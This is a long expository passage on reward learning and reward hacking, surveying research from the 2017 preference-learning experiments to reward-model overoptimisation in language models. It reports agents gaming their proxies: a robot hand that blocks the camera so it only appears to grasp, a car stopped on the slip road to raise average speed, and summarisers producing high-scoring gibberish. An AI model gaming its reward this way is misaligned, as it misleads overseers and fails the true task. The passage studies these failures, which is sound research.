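In all of these tasks, the hidden reward was a hand-written formula used as a proxy for the true objective. The backflip tested the original idea better because no reward for it existed. One of the researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, while the simulated robot, a single leg with a foot, accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With similar effort, other agents learned to run on one leg and to keep level with the traffic in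 Enduro.

For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it came out as

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor term + 0.05 × backward slide),

where the motor term multiplies the commands to the joints by the speeds at which they turn. The robot trained on this formula did do backflips, but OpenAI judged them "a lot less elegant" than the learned ones. The comparison is suggestive and no more than that. It involved one trick, and the people who judged the elegance had invented the method.

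By OpenAI's count, the 900 answers amount to about 900 bits, or some 113 bytes, whereas the program for the hand-written reward takes up around 200 characters. The person therefore supplied no more information than a programmer could type. Learning had the advantage in this case because the person was reacting to what the robot actually did and could judge it by eye, whereas the programmers had to work out in advance which combination of heights and speeds would look right.

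### An endless rally and a hand in front of a camera

The same experiments produced early examples of learned rewards going wrong. In one test, the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training and did not update the reward model after that. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It could in principle keep the ball going back and forth in the same sequence for ever.

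Christiano and colleagues explained that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so they presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. If a lost point is worth -1 and everything else about 0, no strategy does better than an endless rally. Leike, Martic and Legg added that an agent that keeps exploring reaches situations where the reward model has had no feedback and may overestimate the reward. Human error did not cause the failure, because the comparisons in this test came from the program that looked up the real score.

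In the other case, the error came entirely from the people giving feedback. They judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick, and more comparisons from the same viewers would have reinforced it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

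In terms of U = V + X, the Pong agent exploited an error in the reward model's fit to its data, and the robot hand exploited an error in the data itself. New examples can correct an error in the fit if someone sees the bad behaviour and labels it, so Christiano and colleagues recommended collecting feedback throughout training. Errors in the data are harder to correct because the people labelling the behaviour think it is good. In the robot hand's case, an engineer could see what was happening and change what the labellers saw.

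Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments, and suggested using richer kinds of feedback, such as language (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017).

### The reward modelling agenda

In 2018 Leike and colleagues turned the method into a research programme. A reward model learns from a user what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The programme assumes that models can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it.

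The second assumption has an analogue in computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a huge amount of computation, but checking a proposed trip is quick. If human tasks are similar, people can train agents to do things that people could not do themselves. Some tasks are clearly not like this. Judging whether "yes" is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering the question, although asking for an explanation may help.

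Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that are too hard for an unaided person to evaluate. Someone who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel cannot read thousands of drafts, but could train simpler agents to summarise the plot and check the characters' development, and then judge the drafts with their help. Each generation of agents would help people evaluate the next. If the evaluators overlook some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may push that aspect in any direction, which is the same problem as Yudkowsky's missing value. It was an open question whether mistakes would grow or shrink from one generation to the next.

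They also argued that a suitable reward function must exist. If some acceptable course of behaviour is possible, a reward function could reward only acceptable behaviour, and an agent that maximised it would behave acceptably. The argument is valid, but it applies equally to hand-written rewards, and it does not show that a reward model can learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

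Leike and colleagues wrote that a reward model that captures most but not all aspects of an objective can lead an agent to degenerate solutions, and they called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. One reason is that common neural network designs extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the predicted reward can rise without limit as inputs become more extreme.

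In follow-up Atari experiments, also from 2018, the learned reward closely tracked the real one in some of the nine games, including BeamRider, but tracked it poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers also froze the reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The predicted reward (the proxy) kept rising while the real score (the true objective) collapsed. This is called overoptimisation, and it occurred with a reward model that had been good enough to train the first agent well.

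### Good planners, bad planners and the same behaviour

The preference experiments tried to recover what people want from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether anyone's behaviour determines what they want, even if an observer knows all of it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

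p(R) = π.

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. Someone who eats cake every afternoon may like cake and be good at getting what she wants. She may dislike cake but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would please her. Or she may want nothing, and eat cake because her planner produces that behaviour for any reward. For every reward function, some planner yields exactly her behaviour, so watching her for longer does not show which reward function is hers.

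Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, and found that the principle fails here. Let c be the length of a few lines of code. Then

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

because running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour. It is also easy to go from the behaviour back to an absurd explanation. One of these pays the person 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and pairs this reward with a planner that always takes the best-paid action. Hence

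K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

for every pair that fits the behaviour, including the true one. No explanation can be more than slightly simpler than the absurd ones.

A description in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want is also about as simple as the true one. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward, so −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. The description grows by only two minus signs. A system that settled on −R as the person's reward would work to bring about what the person least wants.

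Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. All their claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. They restricted the result to languages in which operations such as changing a sign are short, which seems fair.

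### Are modest assumptions enough?

The usual reply is that preferences need not be inferred from behaviour alone, because we can add a few modest assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree. They call their result "no reason for despair" and point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often reach similar conclusions, so they must share assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations.

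The reply works well against the strangest cases. The assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the woman who hates cake but always eats it, and the one who wants nothing. But it does not rule out the possibility that she wants to do exactly what she does every time and never makes a mistake, so it does not settle how to tell a preference from a mistake.

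A stronger assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. Under an assumption of this kind, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching the same agent either in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates for future rewards. This is a good answer to the problem of the coast road and the motorway, but not to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because it assumes that the observer already knows how the agent plans.

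The values an observer infers from someone's behaviour depend on what the observer assumes about how people choose. Suppose someone smokes on nine out of ten occasions when they could. If they are noisily rational, the Bradley-Terry rule implies that smoking is worth log 9, or about 2.2 points, more to them than not smoking. But suppose craving adds 3 points to the pull of a cigarette without making it any more worth having. Then not smoking is worth about 0.8 points more to them. Both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so further observations would only make an observer who assumes noisy rationality more certain of the 2.2. If the smoker says they want to quit, the observer still needs an assumption about how far to believe what people say about themselves.

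AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) also starts from the need for an assumption about how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the real relationship "practically impossible to fully capture" in a simple model. Designers who learn an objective from people no longer have to list what people value, but they still have to write down, or build in without noticing, a theory of how people's behaviour departs from their values.

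A crude theory of human error is good enough for a backflip, since the person knows what they are looking for and can see whether it happened. The theory matters much more for gambling, overeating or anything else that people do and regret. The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time allows for slips of attention, which tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. But the theory mattered even for the robot hand, because the viewers all saw the same misleading picture, so their mistakes were in the same direction and didn't cancel out.

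## Proofs and experiments on incomplete proxies (2018-2023)

A proxy can leave out something people value, or it can include everything they value but get the weights wrong. Hand-written objectives tend to omit things, whereas a model trained on thousands of human judgements should give some weight to every consideration that affected those judgements, even if the weights are wrong. If wrong weights do little harm and omissions do a lot, a learned proxy could be safer than a hand-written one without being especially accurate.

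### Dividing 100 units between two values

Suppose someone has 100 units of effort to divide between two things they value, a and b, and both have diminishing returns:

V = √a + √b, with a + b = 100.

The best split is 50 units each, which gives V = 14.14. Now let a system maximise a proxy that gives b the weight w instead of 1:

U = √a + w√b.

The system shifts effort from one to the other until the last unit spent on each adds the same amount to U, which happens when √b = w√a. The true value of the result is then

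V = 10(1 + w) / √(1 + w²).

| Weight on b | Units to a | Units to b | V | Share of the best possible V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 95% |
| 1/10 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 | 77% |
| 0 (omitted) | 100 | 0 | 10 | 71% |

Halving the weight of b causes a loss of only 5%. Cutting it to a tenth causes a loss of 23%, most of the 29% that would be lost by omitting b altogether. A learned model could easily end up with a weight that small if b hardly ever varied in its training examples.

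Even with the omission, 71% of the value remains in this example, whereas Yudkowsky predicted a near-total loss. The loss is limited because b cannot fall below zero, and having none of it forfeits its benefits but does no other harm.

### Omitted values fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an omission does more harm than this. In their model, a state of the world consists of L attributes that a person values, such as the quality and the diversity of the posts on a social network. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, so past some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

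Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards the proxy.

That may not be a disaster, as the square-root example shows, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is. For any level of V, however bad, optimising the proxy will eventually push V below that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every optimisation method, every choice of included attributes and every way of weighting them, provided that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. That condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. It is enough that V and the resource cost are both sums of separate terms for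 each attribute, that the cost of another unit never shrinks towards zero, and that the value gained per unit of cost keeps falling towards zero as an attribute grows.

A second invented example meets these conditions. Let

V = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b), with a + b = 10,

and let either attribute go as low as −3. Each attribute can contribute at most 1 point when it is high, but the loss grows very fast once it is negative.

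| Weight on b | a | b | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.987 |
| 1/2 | 5.35 | 4.65 | 1.986 |
| 1/10 | 6.15 | 3.85 | 1.977 |
| 0 (omitted) | 13.00 | −3.00 | −18.1 |

In this case even a weight ten times too small lowers V by only half of one per cent, while omitting the attribute ruins the outcome. If the minimum were −10 instead of −3, the omission would lower V to about −22,000. The theorem covers only incomplete proxies, meaning those that ignore an attribute entirely, so it does not apply to underweighted values.

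The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. In a simulation, V rose at first, then levelled off and fell. V eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes made up the proxy.

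The theorem assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the included ones for resources. Many do, but pursuing one valuable thing sometimes also secures another. A factory that optimises output, for example, may have to keep its workers healthy. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises a fixed proxy indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies work by relaxing these assumptions.

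### Leaving the rest alone, or changing the proxy in time

One remedy is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, V, since nothing else has changed. But someone must tell the robot which attributes to hold constant, and the proxy was incomplete because nobody could list them all. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world as a whole instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected this to remain hard to do reliably.

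The other remedy is for the person to change the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching the robot off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The paper therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and lowers one attribute only to raise another. It proves that if the proxy consists of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, every small enough step that raises the proxy also raises V.

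In the square-root example, suppose the world starts with 90 units in a and 10 in b, so that V is 12.65. An extra unit of b is worth about three times as much as an extra unit of a, so the person can give the robot an incomplete proxy that contains only b. V rises as the robot moves the first 40 units from a to b, which makes the split equal. If the robot continues, V falls and ends at 10, so the person has to step in before the robot has gone too far.

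If the robot also holds constant the attributes that the current proxy leaves out, the process converges on the best possible state. Either way, the person must know which attributes matter most at each stage, and the robot must move slowly compared with the person's reactions and not obstruct changes to the proxy. These are strong requirements, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubted that a very capable system would meet the last one.

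### When ignoring one side is the right choice

Diminishing returns are also central to Stuart Armstrong's blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), which considers a system that is uncertain which objective is correct. A robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. One candidate reward gives 1 point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left reward being correct and cannot get more evidence. To maximise expected reward, it should go left and stay there for ever.

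Armstrong argued that this policy isn't a failure, even though it looks like a clear one because a tiny difference in probability makes the right square irrelevant. Suppose someone values only time on the right, and knows that their reward is as likely to be the robot's favourite as not. They would agree to this policy in advance, because a robot that shuttled back and forth would waste turns in the middle. If the result still seems wrong, he suggested, people must know something about their values that the example leaves out.

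The most important such fact may be that values have diminishing returns. Armstrong changed the rewards so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1). This falls very slowly and is still about 0.07 after a million turns. But the best policy now keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as neither reward has zero probability. After about 3,000 turns on the left, a robot that is 90% sure of the left reward should expect more from a first turn on the right than from another on the left.

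The shape of the proxy can therefore matter more than its weights. In the square-root example, a proxy of 0.501a + 0.499b has almost exactly the right weights but treats both values as linear. The system puts all 100 units into a, and V is 10, the same as if the proxy left out b. With the same weights and the correct square roots, the loss is negligible. One commenter on the post warned that a system may find it hard to infer exactly how fast returns diminish, and that errors in this could cause milder versions of the same problem.

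Armstrong listed three other conditions for not fearing such results unduly:

- The system averages over the candidate rewards instead of optimising the likeliest one.
- The candidate rewards are on comparable scales, so that one with very large numbers does not dominate.
- The correct reward is among the candidates, and the system does not assign it a low probability because it is complicated.

He thought the last condition was the hardest to ensure. When it fails, the system has in effect omitted a value, because averaging cannot include a reward that is not on the list. Complex values are at particular risk of being omitted, since learning methods commonly favour simple hypotheses.

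The outcome also depends on whether the two candidate rewards allow a compromise. If some option satisfies both fairly well, a robot that maximises their average will choose it. But if whatever serves one harms the other, a small error in the probabilities can lead the robot to maximise the wrong one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the post assumes the robot cannot learn more about the true reward. He added that when it can, finding out more is almost always better than optimising its current best guess, and Armstrong agreed.

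### Small errors in weight that cost a lot

The square-root example also favours underweighted values. The first unit of b is extremely valuable, so an optimiser keeps some b whenever its weight is positive. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent that has accurate data on how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or do the opposite. For some trade-offs between the two measures, the best plan sacrifices customer satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction is part of the objective.

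A proxy can also reward something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal, which is the only source of true reward. Suppose that the final goal gives 100 points, but going there commits the agent to about 1,000 unrewarded steps, for an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy gives 5 points per step at the intermediate goal, the agent does best under the proxy by staying there, and it never receives any true reward. (The ratio of the two rewards follows the paper, but the 1,000 steps are invented.) The 5-point error is small compared with 100, but it recurs at every step.

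Wrong weights are often less harmful than omissions. They do the least damage when the proxy includes diminishing returns, the weights are not wildly off, and the agent cannot repeatedly exploit the same small error.

### When can a better score never make things worse?

Instead of sorting the errors a proxy can contain, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a completely safe proxy would look like. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. They call a proxy U and a true objective V hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

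U(π′) > U(π) but V(π′) < V(π).

If no such pair exists, U and V are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true value. The definition makes no assumption about which policies training will pass through, because researchers cannot reliably predict them.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point.

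- A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. No plan that scores higher on the other two rooms is worse overall.
- A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 point, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

Wrong weights can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that treats them as equal is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. In this example, whether a proxy is safe depends on whether the details it neglects can add up to more than something it rewards, rather than on whether it omits those details or misweights them.

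All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable in the case where each room is worth 1 point. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has average scores of U = 0.5 and V = 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time has U = 0.4 and V = 1.4. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy score but the lower true value.

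The general proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation, usually with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. If random policies are allowed, small changes to a policy can shift its visit counts in every direction that the environment permits. Unless U and V increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues concluded that on the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as V does or give every policy the same score. The same result holds when only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, are considered.

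For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* stated that they always do if at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in this statement, which fails when all the visit counts lie on a single line. It also re-proved the result for infinite sets as a special case of a broader theorem about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world.

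### From hackable to unsafe

Skalse and colleagues inferred that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommended that developers use learned rewards to help train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deploying it, instead of treating a high score as evidence that it behaves well. They also argued that a reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to people's broader values, so giving a system a modest goal is not enough to make it safe.

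The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem does not show that optimising a hackable proxy will go badly. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to encounter it. The half-weight proxy in the square-root example is hackable because it scores the 80-20 split above the better 50-50 split, but optimising it completely still achieves 95% of the best possible V. Likewise, a robot that fully optimises the proxy that omits the kitchen will clean the attic and the bedroom every time.

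Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. In one of their examples, a policy that solved climate change might score badly on washing dishes. This counts as a reversal, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They suggested that later work should ignore small losses or take account of how likely training is to reach each policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would count hacking as having occurred when true reward is below a set level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy, and proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on that pair.

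### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

A theorem can show that failures are possible without showing how often they happen. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. The tasks were directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues distinguished three kinds of faulty proxy. A misweighted proxy covers the right concerns with the wrong weights, an ontological one measures a concern by different means than the true reward does, and one with the wrong scope measures a concern over too small an area or too short a time.

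| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did V fall in larger models? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
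| COVID | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

With five of the nine proxies, larger models achieved a lower V. When the proxy in the traffic task was average speed, small models learned to merge a car onto a motorway by slowing the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road instead. This raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the people in the stopped car never got to work.

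Misweighted proxies did harm in one case out of four, and the other kinds did harm in four out of five. The contrast is sharper when the proxies are sorted by what they leave out. The COVID proxy ignores political cost, the diabetes proxy ignores money, and the scope proxy ignores traffic elsewhere, and V fell in all three. This fits the idea that omissions are worse than wrong weights, but the sample is only nine proxies, all chosen by the researchers. The diabetes result also depends on treating cost as the true objective, which suits a patient who struggles to pay for insulin but not everyone.

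Another misweighted proxy, the one for Riverraid, did no harm as models grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, V rose at first and then fell. A proxy that is safe under one increase in capability may therefore fail under another. They also gave agents finer control or better observations in some tasks, and V again tended to decline.

The sudden drops were hard to predict from the earlier trend. The larger model had found a different strategy, such as stopping the car, rather than doing slightly more of what smaller models did. In most cases the proxy and V were positively correlated, even among outcomes from the trained model, so a positive correlation did not rule out hacking. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tested had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy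 as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

All nine proxies were hand-written, so these experiments show how written rewards fail as agents improve but cannot show whether learned ones do better.

### Walking into a wall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used geometry to explain why V often rises before it falls. The possible visit counts form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function defines a direction in the space containing this shape. The angle between the directions for U and V measures how much the two reward functions differ, and an angle of zero means they rank all policies identically.

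As a two-dimensional example, suppose an agent starts in the south-west corner of a room that measures 10 metres from west to east and 5 metres from south to north. The proxy gives 1 point for each metre the agent moves north or east. The true objective gives 2 points for each metre north and subtracts 1 for each metre east. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to walk north-east.

| Position | U | V |
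|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| North wall, 5 metres along | 10 | 5 |
| North-east corner | 15 | 0 |

Going north-east raises V because the gain from moving north outweighs the loss from moving east. At the north wall, the agent can raise the proxy only by going east, which lowers V. The rewards are unchanged, but the wall blocks the northward movement that raised both.

In a real problem the shape has many more dimensions and sides, and the direction of travel changes at each new side. The proxy also improves less per unit of distance, so the path turns further from the proxy's own direction and V becomes more likely to fall. A smaller angle between U and V makes a fall less likely. This explanation does not require the error to be random, whereas *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* traces such failures to the tail of a random error.

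Karwowski and colleagues measured how often V rises and then falls in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. V fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often a deployed system would fail. It does show that a reversal can be possible for almost every proxy and still not occur in most runs.

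The geometry also provides a rule for when to stop. Suppose designers know that the angle between U and V is at most θ. They should stop as soon as

(gain in U) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward),

where the distance is between visit counts and the size is the fastest possible gain in U per unit of distance. Beyond that point, some true objective within the angle θ would get worse. In the room, the angle is about 72 degrees, so the agent should stop when its progress drops below 95% of the maximum. Along the north wall it drops to 71%, so the agent stops at the wall, where V is highest.

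The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost this reward because it guards against every objective within the angle, including ones nobody has. If the true objective in the room gave 2 points for each metre north and 1 for each metre east, V would be 15 at the wall and 20 in the corner. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 72 degrees would still stop at the wall and lose a quarter of the value.

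The losses were smaller when the angle was small, so a more accurate proxy allows more optimisation. But the designer needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because if the limit is too low, the agent can do as badly as if it had never stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggested estimating the limit from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Visit counts also take a lot of work to estimate for large systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this paper and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's with other work on reducing risk by limiting how hard a system optimises, an approach that requires some idea of where the proxy starts to fail.

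## Measuring how learned reward models fail under optimisation (2020-2026)

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI began to measure how well learned reward models work when a language model optimises them hard. They found that performance on the true objective first rises and then falls, as it had with several hand-written rewards. By 2022 they had formulas for this rise and fall.

### Good summaries, then gibberish

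Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a series of summarisers against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. They varied only the size of the KL penalty, since a smaller penalty lets the summariser move further from its starting point. Labelers then compared each summariser's output with the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts.

Light optimisation produced summaries that labelers liked better. With heavier optimisation, labelers' approval fell short of the reward model's prediction and then dropped. Eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

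The paper prints samples from a summariser with a KL divergence of about 250 nats. For a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a profane, misspelt request for change. Most of the other samples follow the same template, in which someone stubbornly does something despite a reasonable compromise, this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer begs for help. The template scored well for posts about broken fridges, flatmates and ex-girlfriends. The final plea may come from the same fault that made a smaller reward model give higher scores to summaries ending in "What should I do?".

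The summarisers behind the paper's main results had moved only 14 to 18 nats, and at that distance the method worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on human examples. Part of this success is due to longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the feedback-trained models' figures by only about five percentage points.

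Stiennon and colleagues also optimised a hand-written proxy, ROUGE, and three learned reward models in the same way, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Summary quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. The reward models were also more accurate than ROUGE on ordinary summaries.

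### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing a whole curve with human labelers is expensive, because each point on it needs a large number of fresh judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the true objective. They called it the gold reward model and proceeded as follows:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human judgements, and treated its score as V.
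2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts. The gold model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, every time and without noise. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept back for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on these comparisons, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

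They set the starting model's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations. One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with only 12 million parameters picked these answers as the number of draws grew:

| Number of draws (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
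| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appears within ten draws, and further searching replaces it with worse answers that the proxy scores higher. The gold model is also wrong here, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge. Single questions give erratic results like these, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

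### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. Broadly, *a* determines how fast the gold score rises and *b* how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than if it had been fitted to them afterwards.

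The formula gives the best amount of optimisation directly. For best-of-n, R = ad − bd², and its slope is a − 2bd. The slope reaches zero at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 standard deviations high and comes at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1 for large n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 draws. If b is 0.1 instead, the peak is twice as high and comes at 25 nats.

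| Number of draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | R when b = 0.2 | R when b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 | 2.50 |

Halving b moves the peak from 1,400 draws to 200 billion, far more than anyone would draw in practice. Even with the worse proxy, increasing the draws from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only about 7% of the gain. Drawing too many samples in best-of-n does fairly little harm in this example because the KL divergence grows slowly with n.

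Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since training can continue for as long as someone pays for it. Its formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where R = b·d. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. The peak is then at 7.4 nats with a height of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. The position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small error in estimating b could lead a developer to stop far too early or too late. (The formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.)

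The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in proxy score to reach a given gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

Gao and colleagues connected the constants to the variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpreted the amount by which a falls short of that slope as regressional error. Independent, normally distributed error can only slow the rise in V, so something else must cause the later fall. They attributed most of b to extremal error, because optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

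### What moves the peak

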